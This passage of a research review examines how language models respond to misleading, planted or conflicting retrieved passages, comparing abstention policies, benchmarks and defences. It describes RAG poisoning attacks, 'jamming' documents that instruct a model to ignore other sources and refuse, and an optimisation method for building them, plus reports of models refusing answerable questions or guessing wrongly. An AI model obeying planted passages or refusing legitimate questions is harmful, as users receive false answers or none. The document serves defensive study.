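- Misleading: one evidence passage has its answer replaced with a false one, and the other four are near misses.

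For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the program replaced "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. It could make a clean replacement for 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items. The comparisons between missing and misleading evidence use only these items.

The three models were Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all in compressed versions that fit on a home graphics card. Each reply had to state whether the model was answering or abstaining, which avoids the problem of interpreting a vague reply. Setiawan compared five policies:

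1. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the context and does not explain when to abstain.
2. The prompt adds that the model should abstain if the context does not contain enough information.
3. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step about whether the context is sufficient before deciding.
4. A program compares the answer from the second policy with the model's closed-book answer, and abstains if they conflict.
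5. A separate program checks whether any passage contradicts the closed-book answer, and abstains if one does.

The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets. The last two columns show how often a model abstained on questions that it answers correctly under the second policy when given supportive evidence.

| Policy | Answered with misleading evidence | Answered with supportive evidence | Abstained needlessly, supportive | Abstained needlessly, degraded |
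|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Abstain if insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition | 8.7% |
| Reason first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Compare with closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Check passages for contradiction | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Under the second policy, the models almost always abstained when the evidence was missing. Setiawan reports that they answered at most 3% of questions, and no model answered more than 1% of the questions used for the comparison. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions under the same instruction. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted answer, 3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

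Multiplying the two figures gives an approximate echo rate:

0.416 × 0.63 ≈ 0.26

The result is approximate because the two figures are averaged differently. The 41.6% weights the six combinations of model and question set equally, while the 63% pools all the answers, so combinations with more answers count for more. Calculated from the published figures for each combination, the echo rate is 26.8% if the combinations count equally and 22.9% if every question counts equally. The second rate is lower because HotpotQA has more questions and fewer echoes.

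The instruction to abstain helped, since without it the models answered 58.2% of the questions that came with misleading evidence. But when the evidence was supportive, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 46% of those answers had been correct.

Reasoning about whether the evidence was sufficient added little, and all of the average improvement came from Phi. On Natural Questions, Phi's answer rate with misleading evidence fell from 43.1% to 25.7%, but Phi also began abstaining on 16% of the supported questions it could answer. Llama's rate stayed at 74.3% on Natural Questions and rose from 27.9% to 30.9% on HotpotQA. One would expect this small overall effect if the models were following the instruction, because a model that reasons carefully about whether a misleading passage contains an answer will conclude that it does.

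### How much of this is a failure?

GRAB-RAG counts every answer to misleading evidence as a failure, even a correct one. That is a strict standard for these models, which answered only 12% of the eligible questions correctly without documents and so usually lacked the knowledge to reject the planted answer. The prompts also told them to use only the context. A careful person with the same instructions and no knowledge of the song might well have answered "Anne Archer" too.

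The experiment therefore gives better evidence about the instruction than about the models' judgement. Adding "say if you don't have enough information" to a prompt protects well against empty search results but much less against false ones. Larger models with more knowledge might reject more of the planted answers, but Setiawan did not test any.

The models abstained on some questions even though the false passage contained an answer. When given misleading evidence under the second policy, they answered an average of 63% of the Natural Questions items but only 20% of the HotpotQA items. Setiawan suggests that replacing a name in a HotpotQA passage often breaks the chain of facts that the question depends on, which makes the passage look inconsistent.

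A simpler explanation is that models may abstain on HotpotQA because some of the evidence is missing, without detecting anything false. Each question is built on two passages, but the misleading version includes only one of them, along with four related passages that don't supply the missing evidence. The Natural Questions result is therefore a cleaner measure of whether models detect false claims, and it is also the worse of the two results.

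Incoherent replacements explain little of the abstention. Setiawan rated 200 replacements and found 13% incoherent, including one that had Indonesia fighting the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. Leaving out the incoherent ones raised the average answer rate across all five policies only from 33.0% to 34.1%.

### Caution or general reluctance

Phi looks much more cautious than the other two models if we consider only the misleading evidence. The next table shows how often each model answered Natural Questions items when told to abstain if the information was insufficient. The last column divides the answer rate with misleading evidence by the answer rate with supportive evidence.

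| Model | Missing | Misleading | Supportive | Misleading ÷ supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 43.1% | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 71.3% | 90.8% | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 74.3% | 89.4% | 0.83 |

Phi answered little more than half of the questions even when every passage supported the correct answer. After adjusting for this low baseline answer rate, its advantage over Qwen nearly disappears. Setiawan made the same adjustment across all five policies and both question sets, and got 48.7% for Phi, 48.0% for Qwen and 51.1% for Llama.

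The adjustment is rough, because the supportive figures cover all 500 questions and the misleading figures cover only the 202 with a clean replacement. The supportive version also repeats the one relevant passage five times on Natural Questions, while the false passage appears once. A version with one true passage and four near misses would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, a low rate of wrong answers means little unless we also know how often the same model answers questions that it should.

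### Checking the answer against memory

The fourth policy checks for false claims by comparing the answer from the context with the model's parametric knowledge. The program first asks the model to answer from the context, and abstains if the model does. It then asks the same question without documents. If the model abstains this time, or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, the program keeps the answer from the context. Otherwise it compares the wording of the two answers, keeps the answer from the context if they largely overlap, and abstains if they don't.

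This cut the answer rate with misleading evidence to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers with supportive evidence, because the closed-book answers were mostly wrong. The model's memory and the passage disagree both when the model is right and the passage is false, and when the passage corrects the model's mistake. The program treats these cases the same way, so it rejects many of the corrections that retrieval is meant to provide.

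The check's effect depends on how willing a model is to answer from memory. Qwen often gave confident closed-book answers, and the check discarded 74.7% of its correct answers on Natural Questions. Phi declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions without documents, so there was rarely a closed-book answer to compare. The check discarded only 4.5% of Phi's correct answers on HotpotQA, but it also lowered how often Phi answered when given misleading evidence only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

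The fifth policy replaces the comparison of wording with a natural language inference model, which classifies a text as supporting a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. The system abstains if any passage contradicts the statement that the closed-book answer is the answer to the question. This policy discarded fewer correct answers when the evidence was supportive, 31.0% compared with 49.8%, and was almost as strict when the evidence was misleading. It fails when the closed-book answer matches the planted answer, because the planted passage then doesn't contradict it. When Llama still answered from misleading evidence on Natural Questions under this policy, none of its answers were correct.

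To find out how much of the needless abstention came from unreliable memory, Setiawan repeated the check for Llama on Natural Questions with the true answer in place of the closed-book one. A real system would not have the true answer. Needless abstention with supportive evidence fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, so wrong closed-book answers had caused almost all of it. With degraded evidence, it fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%.

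Degraded evidence differs from supportive evidence mainly in that it includes two near misses, so the inference model probably treats many irrelevant passages as contradictions. Misleading evidence includes four near misses, so some of the policy's apparent success against false passages may come from this error, though Setiawan did not check which passages triggered the abstentions.

### When the passages contradict each other

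In a further test, Schuster and colleagues showed models two conflicting answers, which GRAB-RAG never does. They reused the fictional descriptions and invented sources from their study of repetition, added a third option, "Can't be answered", and measured how much probability each model gave it. When neither description named a source, this option was the best answer because nothing in the prompt could settle which description was right. The table orders the models by the probability they gave the option in that case, from highest to lowest.

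| Model | No sources named | Sources named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 1.3% |
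| OLMo-2-7B | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These percentages are average probabilities, not the share of cases in which a model chose the option. Eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% when no source was named. OLMo-2-32B and Qwen2.5-32B are the same size, but one gave it almost no probability and the other gave it more than 50%.

Naming the sources had no consistent effect on how often models declined to answer. A named government agency may have made Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B more willing to choose an answer, but Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B gave "Can't be answered" about 10 percentage points more often when sources were named.

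Most of the models put nearly all the probability on the two conflicting claims, even when they had an explicit option to abstain. So contradictory context does not reliably lead a model to abstain, although it is insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

### Declining for the right reason

A model that often refuses to answer will reject many flawed contexts by chance. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) therefore required models to identify what was wrong with the context as well as to decline. They took questions that the strongest models in the test could answer and had language models introduce one of six kinds of flaw, including ambiguity, missing information, a false assumption in the question, and contradiction, such as two different figures for a company's revenue. Other models checked the altered cases, and a person who reviewed a sample approved 93%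 of the single-document cases and 88% of the multi-document ones.

Each flaw came in three strengths. The model was supposed to answer despite the mildest and refuse for the other two. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the code for the right kind of flaw.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models declined, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as an error. Models often cited "missing information" when the actual flaw was different.

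A single measure of refusal can be misleading. With one document, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. When it was right to refuse, it gave the right reason only about half the time. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (correlation of −0.78).

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than a percentage point. Training on examples of preferred replies had a larger effect on OLMo models, so developers can probably influence when a model declines to answer.

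Setiawan's models were misled by fluent false statements that nothing else in the context contradicted. None of the six flaws that Muhamed and colleagues tested is of this kind. Contradiction comes closest, but a model can detect it by comparing parts of the text, without knowing which part is true. The study therefore mostly measured whether models can judge if the context is sufficient to answer the question, and found that even these judgements were unreliable.

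### Does training models to reason make them abstain less?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found signs that models that reason before answering are less likely to notice gaps in the evidence. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions contained false assumptions, had no known answer, or concerned events after the model's training.

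Two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average when abstention was appropriate than versions without this training. They often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. A larger reasoning budget generally made abstention worse, although it improved accuracy on questions that had answers.

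*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can often recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. One likely cause is that their training usually includes only solvable problems and rewards correct final answers, so it never rewards abstaining.

Later evidence suggests the effect is less general. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after standard training in mathematical reasoning. The table shows how often the model abstained on questions where it should have.

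| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to abstain when appropriate | 59.5% | 49.9% |
| Does not mention abstention | 38.7% | 45.2% |

Training made the model less likely to abstain when the prompt asked it to, but more likely to abstain when the prompt did not. The two studies also started with different kinds of models. Li and colleagues started with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so their training may have taught it some general habits of good answering. Kirichenko and colleagues started with finished chat models, which had already learned those habits and could lose them.

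Neither study used poisoned passages. If reasoning training makes a model answer more often, the attack success rate rises only when some of the extra answers repeat the planted claim. A change in how often a model abstains is therefore not evidence that it has become easier or harder to persuade.

### Caution without documents

Developers and testing firms often measure how readily a model abstains when it lacks the answer, usually without supplying any documents. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%.

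GPT-5 and Grok 4 each failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions in that group, or about 49% of all questions, while Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to about 39% of all questions. The rest of the 61%, about 12% of all questions for GPT-5 and 22% for Grok 4, were mostly abstentions. Two models that know the same amount can therefore differ considerably in how often they guess. Newer models have since replaced these two, which date from 2025.

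Some smaller models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, had lower accuracy but also a low hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that such models may suit systems with search tools, because they can identify when a search is needed. But this kind of caution doesn't protect against false documents, because a model that searches for an answer it lacks has little knowledge with which to check what it finds.

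The other experiments suggest that models that are cautious without documents are often less cautious with them. In Joren and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents, but on fewer than a fifth with them. Phi-4-mini abstained on about two thirds of the Natural Questions items without documents, but it answered 82% of the eligible ones when Setiawan gave it misleading evidence and no rule about abstaining. The models that Metales and colleagues tested accepted almost none of the claims about invented people before reading a report, but some accepted most of them afterward.

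None of these comparisons shows that the two kinds of caution are unrelated across models. Testing that would require running the same models with and without false documents, and checking whether those that guess least often without documents also repeat false claims least often with them. The refusal rates of consumer search assistants can't answer this question either, because each assistant chooses its own sources.

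### Documents that make a model refuse

Attackers can also exploit a model's tendency to abstain. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes "jamming", in which a single planted document stops a system from answering a question that its other documents answer. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, or a person might do it to hide news reports about a conviction.

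A jamming document has two parts. The first is the question, which gets the document retrieved, as in the attack by Zou and colleagues. The second makes the model decline by leading it to reply that it lacks information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that it can't provide misleading information. In its simplest version, this second part tells the model to ignore the other documents and give one of these replies.

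The researchers also developed a version without an instruction. A program starts with 50 meaningless symbols, repeatedly tries replacing one of them with random word fragments, and keeps whichever replacement brings the system's reply closest to a refusal. The attacker only needs to ask the system questions and edit one document, without knowing which language model or retriever the system uses. The resulting text need not make any claim, so fact-checking the document would not necessarily catch it.

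Users are also less likely to notice a jamming attack than a false answer. They can look up a wrong episode count, but they have no specific fact to check when the response is that the documents don't contain enough information, and models often give this response for good reasons. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be more vulnerable to jamming. They note that the attack partly exploits a model's tendency to decline questions that seem unsafe.

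Stricter abstention gives a system limited protection, because an attacker can trigger it deliberately. If a system abstains whenever two passages disagree, as a strict reading of sufficiency would require, an attacker can hide the fact that season 4 of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes without persuading the model of anything. One page giving 24 is enough to make the system abstain, however many pages give 23. Setiawan's fifth policy has a similar weakness, because a single contradicting passage overrules all the others. To avoid this, a system has to judge which passage is more likely to be true, which abstaining was meant to make unnecessary.

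## Are newer, larger or reasoning models harder to mislead?

Two models of different sizes usually also differ in age, developer and training, so a difference in how easily they are misled rarely has a single explanation. The most useful comparisons vary only one of these factors, for example by giving the same false passages to a small and a large model from one family. So far, such comparisons show no steady improvement with size, release date or reasoning.

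### Larger models

To see whether larger models hold on to their answers more firmly, Naphade measured how far documents moved a model's opinion on the disputed yes-or-no questions in GroupQA. The measure, called plasticity, is the average shift in the probability of "yes":

PL = average of |P(yes | q, D) − P(yes | q)|

Here *q* is a question and *D* is the set of documents found for it. The vertical bars make every shift count as positive, whichever way the model moved. A model that goes from 60% to 75% on one question and from 60% to 45% on another has a plasticity of 0.15.

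Naphade tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 100 questions and fitted this curve:

PL = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

The curve gives 0.147 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.119 for one with 70 billion, so the larger model's opinions move only about a fifth less, though it is nearly nine times the size. Individual models lie well off the curve, which accounts for only 47% of the variation between them.

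The paper's main example suggests a far larger effect, with a plasticity of 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, a tenfold gap. Both values are well below the curve and closely match a different quantity, the change in a model's average probability of "yes".

| Model | Average P(yes) without documents | Average P(yes) with documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.551 | 0.629 | 0.078 |
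| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.671 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.001 |

Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in this calculation. A model that moves up by 15 points on one question and down by 15 on another would score zero, although its plasticity is 0.15. The tenfold gap is therefore probably an artefact of averaging before subtracting.

Other results from the same experiment also count against it. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer to 12.1% of the questions, compared with 17.1% for DeepSeek-R1-8B. When every document opposed a model's original answer, the two models changed their answers at similar rates. Plasticity counts shifts towards both well-supported and false answers, so it is not the same as gullibility.

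Tests with false or outdated text give mixed results on whether larger models are harder to mislead. When Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow an outdated page, the large Llama and Qwen models lost more of their correct answers than the small ones did on medical questions, but fewer on software questions.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B the same retrieved passages for 100 HotpotQA questions. The table shows how many replies contained the planted answer.

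| Planted passages per question | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| One | 60 | 57 |
| Five | 96 | 95 |

One planted passage added 43 replies containing the planted answer for the small model and 49 for the large one. The two models look equally vulnerable when only the totals are compared, because the small model's replies contained the planted answer more often even without planted text. This may be because some HotpotQA questions ask the reader to choose between two named things. The models also differed in more than size, since the large one came from a slightly later release and ran in a compressed version.

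### Clues spread over several documents

Larger models could be easier to mislead when a false conclusion takes some skill to reach. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which no single passage states the planted answer, so the model has to infer it by combining passages. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% with Llama-2-7B. The researchers conclude that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at combining information from different passages.

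Both models answered the same questions, but they differ in nearly every other way. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-2-7B come from different developers and were released more than a year apart, and Gemini probably also follows instructions better.

The 88% figure reflects both an ability to combine clues and the effect of extra wording that made the passages seem authoritative. The attack could try up to 25 versions of this wording on each question until one worked. The next table shows the success rate on Natural Questions with less of this help.

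| Model | No extra wording | One fixed version | Up to 25 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.7% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 49.0% | 65.3% | 83.6% |

Without extra wording, the attack worked about as well on GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the three models, as on the other two. Repeated attempts account for a large part of the final rates, so differences between those rates are weak evidence of differences in reasoning ability.

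Dahal and Xiong tested a similar idea on the two Llama models. For each of 311 HotpotQA questions, they wrote a passage designed to support the planted answer only when combined with a genuine passage. The retriever found both passages in 149 cases. They then removed the planted passage, the genuine one, or both, to see whether the planted answer depended on the combination.

It did so in seven cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and in none for the 70-billion-parameter model. If larger models were more vulnerable because they join clues better, the larger model should have had more such cases. Seven cases are too few to show that larger models are safer, and the clues may have been harder to combine than those in the other attack. The planted answer appeared in 27 of the small model's replies and 18 of the large model's, mostly because the planted passage alone was enough to mislead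 the model.

### Newer models

A newer model can be easier to mislead than an older one from the same developer. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead than GPT-4o in all 15 of their comparisons. Developers change size, training data and style of reply between releases, so comparing models from one company does not isolate the effect of age.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of OpenAI models on the same questions and planted passages. It used three attacks and three question sets, with five planted passages per question. A filter removed the most suspicious group of similar documents before the model read the rest. The results below are averages over the nine combinations of attack and question set.

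| Model | Replies containing the planted answer | Replies containing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 94.6% |

The newer models gave the correct answer more often, but GPT-5 did not consistently name the planted answer less often than GPT-4o. In the combination where the filter missed the most planted text, the rate of naming the planted answer fell with each generation, from 18% to 13% to 10%. In the other combinations, the rates followed no consistent order.

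These rates are low mostly because the filter removed at least 87% of the planted passages in every combination. They also include planted answers that were not caused by a planted passage. In one test on HotpotQA, the filter removed every planted passage, yet 8% of GPT-4o's replies still contained the planted answer. Size again made no clear difference, as Llama-2-7B averaged 7.7% and Llama-2-13B averaged 7.9%.

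Newer models can also improve more against one kind of false text than another. GPT-5.4, for example, resisted invented medical evidence well but was much worse at resisting bare assertions.

### Model families

Claude models have done well in several comparisons between developers. In their 2025 benchmark of poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on Natural Questions with the same retriever and attacks. All ten were substantially vulnerable, but Claude (apparently Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025) was markedly more resistant than the others, especially to attacks meant to produce a particular false answer.

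This result is more convincing because it agrees with an earlier one. In the 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus replaced its correct answers with false ones half as often as GPT-4o did. The two experiments used different questions, false passages and versions of Claude.

However, a model's family doesn't guarantee that it will resist false claims. In the health study by Amirshahi and colleagues, the most damaging documents misled Claude 3.5 Haiku about as badly as every other model. Haiku is the smallest Claude model of its generation, and those documents may have been persuasive enough to hide any difference between families.

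*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared more recent models using a different kind of harm. The planted documents gave dangerous advice, such as how to get around a company's login checks, and an attack counted as successful if the reply passed on usable instructions. Each model received 15 scenarios, each with five harmless documents and two planted ones. The planted documents were always in the context, so the retriever couldn't affect the comparison.

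| Model | Successful attacks, by text matching | Unsafe replies, according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 15 (60.0%) | 1 of 15 |
| Llama 4 | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 14 of 15 |

The middle column doesn't show that GPT-5.3 is harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 4.6. If their combined 16 successes and 14 failures were split at random into two groups of 15, the groups would differ by at least two successes about 72% of the time, so a result of 7 against 9 is ordinary for two equally vulnerable models. Splitting the combined results of GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 the same way would produce a gap as wide as their 7 against 14 only about 1.4% of the time, so Llama 4 was probably more vulnerable, although comparing the highest and lowest of five models exaggerates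 the contrast.

GPT-5.3 also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which its provider required, while the other models ran at 0.3. Temperature controls how much a model varies its wording.

Claude had the second-highest number of successful attacks in the text-matching column, but the lowest number of unsafe replies in the judge model's column. Thornton attributes this to replies that acknowledged the planted material without giving usable instructions. Text matching can't easily distinguish such replies from harmful ones. The judge model also has a weakness, because it was GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test.

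Passing on dangerous instructions is also different from accepting a false claim. A model may refuse to repeat a document it recognises as accurate, or it may accept a false episode count because nothing about the number seems dangerous. Thornton's results are therefore better evidence of how models handle harmful requests than of how much they rely on context.

### Reasoning

Running the same model with and without reasoning keeps its size, age and developer fixed. Naphade recorded a model's answer to a GroupQA question, then asked it to reason step by step about the evidence. On average, the probability of "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. Increases and decreases could again have cancelled out, but the probabilities before and after reasoning were highly correlated, which makes this less likely.

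The test may underestimate what reasoning can do, because the models answered before they reasoned. A model may defend its first answer rather than reconsider it. Setiawan avoided this problem by prompting the models to reason first, but this made them only slightly more likely to abstain when the evidence was misleading.

Reasoning made one model easier to persuade. In the test by Wan, Wu and colleagues, three rounds of revising the evidence raised Qwen-turbo's average belief in the hardest claims by 2.0 points on the five-point scale with reasoning mode on, and by 1.3 points with it off. The model started at about the same level of disbelief in both modes.

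One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model follow an argument without helping it check the premises. Revised evidence contains few internal contradictions, so a model that works through it carefully may find more reasons to accept the claim. GroupQA's web paragraphs were often weak or incomplete, so a model reasoning about them would have found fewer such reasons. This could be tested directly by giving the same model crude and polished evidence for the same claims, with reasoning on and off, and measuring its answers rather than its ratings.

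Training a model to reason changes it more than asking it to write out its steps. Most of the evidence on such training concerns abstention, and some models became more likely to attempt unanswerable questions. Those tests did not use planted passages, so they cannot show whether the training makes models more or less likely to repeat false claims from a document.

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may use their reasoning differently, for example by searching for a second source before answering, which none of these tests allowed.

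### Naming a false answer without endorsing it

Some apparent differences between models may come from the way researchers count successful attacks. Text matching counts even a reply such as "One page gives 24 episodes, but the season had 23" as a success for the attacker. If every endorsement uses the expected wording, the measured rate is

ASR by text matching = share endorsing the planted answer + share naming it without endorsing it

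The following made-up example compares a model that gives short answers with one that explains conflicts between its sources. Each answers 100 questions.

| | Short answers | Explained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the planted answer | 40 | 20 |
| Names the planted answer only to reject it | 0 | 35 |
| Does not name the planted answer | 60 | 45 |
| ASR by text matching | 40% | 55% |
| Endorsement rate | 40% | 20% |

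The second model misleads half as many users but has the higher ASR. Its answers may also be more useful, because they include a warning that one of the sources is wrong.

Some published results include replies that contain both answers. In one test by Jiao and colleagues, 99% of GPT-5's replies contained the correct answer and 13% contained the planted one, so at least 12% must have contained both. GPT-5 had the highest ASR and the highest accuracy of the six models in that test.

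Dahal and Xiong tested how much this matters by scoring the same replies in two ways. They searched each reply for the planted answer, and they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the reply endorsed that answer, with the option of marking it as uncertain. The replies came from Llama-3-8B, with and without the TrustRAG defence, which filters out suspicious passages and prompts the model to resolve conflicts with its own knowledge. The table covers 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each.

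| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answer appears in the text | 60 | 60 |
| Judge finds an endorsement | 35 | 11 |
| Judge is uncertain | 9 | 10 |

The text search showed no benefit from TrustRAG, but the judge's labels showed that it reduced clear endorsements by about two thirds, from 35 to 11. Even if all ten uncertain TrustRAG replies were endorsements, the total would be 21, still well below the 35 without the defence.

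The judge was fairly reliable when it reached a decision. In a sample with many difficult cases, human raters agreed with 64 of its 69 clear verdicts on endorsement. But it was uncertain about another 26 replies, so its counts are better read as ranges than exact rates.

The same problem may affect the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, because Zhurekbay and colleagues also used text matching. GPT-5.2's higher rates could partly reflect longer replies that discuss both sides. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to assess the answers in their benchmark, so Claude's better result there is less likely to depend on whether it mentioned the false claim.

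### Defences that cause new errors

A defence changes the model's input or instructions for every question, including those that it would have answered correctly anyway. An overall ASR hides the errors that this causes. Dahal and Xiong therefore compared each reply with and without the defence and calculated

net reduction = planted answers prevented − planted answers introduced

In the HotpotQA test, TrustRAG removed the planted answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. The researchers read all 40 pairs of replies and confirmed 16 of the 20 removals, but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had named the planted answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. The net reduction was therefore about 10 rather than zero, but the defence still caused six new errors.

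On the same questions with nothing planted in the passages, TrustRAG also raised the number of replies containing the attacker's chosen answer from 17 to 29. The researchers did not check these replies by hand in the same way, so many may again mention the answer without endorsing it.

In Dahal and Xiong's test, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence did more harm than good, raising the number of endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. This result comes from one small model and one wording, so it does not show that warnings generally backfire.

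Fewer endorsements also do not guarantee more correct answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judge could not tell whether the reply was correct in 147 cases with the TrustRAG defence and 80 without it. TrustRAG's replies to these questions were typically about 170 words long, and some may have been too vague to help a user.

How well a defence appears to work can also depend on the number of planted passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the passages' retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 planted answers with one planted passage, but none of 96 with five. The five planted passages filled the entire context and had similar scores, leaving no unusual gap to detect.

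### Which traits have researchers measured in the same model?

A model's reliance on context, response to repetition and tendency to abstain could vary independently. The table below combines results from several experiments, so its figures are comparable only where they use the same measure.

For context reliance, the table shows the share of questions on which one bare assertion produced the planted answer, from Zhurekbay and colleagues. For repetition, it shows either the change in truth ratings, from Bouleimen and colleagues, or the share of false claims accepted after one report and after three copies from the same outlet, from Metales and colleagues. For abstention, it shows either the share of questions that a model declined with documents present, from Joren and colleagues, or the average probability of "Can't be answered" when two unsourced claims conflicted, from Schuster and colleagues.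 An empty cell means that none of these tests included the model.

Only Llama-3.1-8B has a figure in every column of the table. It often adopted a single false assertion and almost never abstained when claims conflicted, but repetition hardly changed its truth ratings. The newest models have only one figure each, so it is not yet clear from this evidence whether the three traits are correlated.

| Model | Context reliance | Repetition effect | Abstention |
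|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | | |
| GPT-5-nano | | −0.04 in truth rating | |
| GPT-4o | 34% | | 31% of questions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | | 52% of questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 64% to 61% accepted | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | | 93% to 100% accepted | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | | 19% of questions |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | | |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | | |
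| phi4 14B | | 21% to 62% accepted | |
| Llama-3.1-70B | | | 43.9% probability |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | +0.10 in truth rating | 1.5% probability |
| Llama 3.2 3B | | 6% to 0% accepted | 2.9% probability |
| Qwen2.5-72B | | | 29.8% probability |
| Qwen2.5-7B | | +1.01 in truth rating | 2.0% probability |
| Gemma-3-4B | | +0.98 in truth rating | 1.3% probability |

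## What happens in the search assistants people use?

Researchers choose the passages a model reads in a laboratory test, but in a search assistant the company's software chooses them, and outsiders usually see only the question, the answer and some links. The software also determines whether to search, writes the search query and gives the model instructions that the user never sees. Any of these steps can cause a false answer.

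*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on false claims from Russian propaganda. Each chatbot could decide whether to search the web, as it would in ordinary use. A chatbot that answered correctly may therefore have read a false page and rejected it, or it may never have seen one.

### Failures before the model starts writing

Many wrong answers about the news seem to come from the search rather than the model. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a test in which six chatbots each answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting, over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots got 1,497 of the 12,600 answers wrong, and three language models sorted these errors by cause. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had not found a relevant page. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the same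 subject with different facts. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

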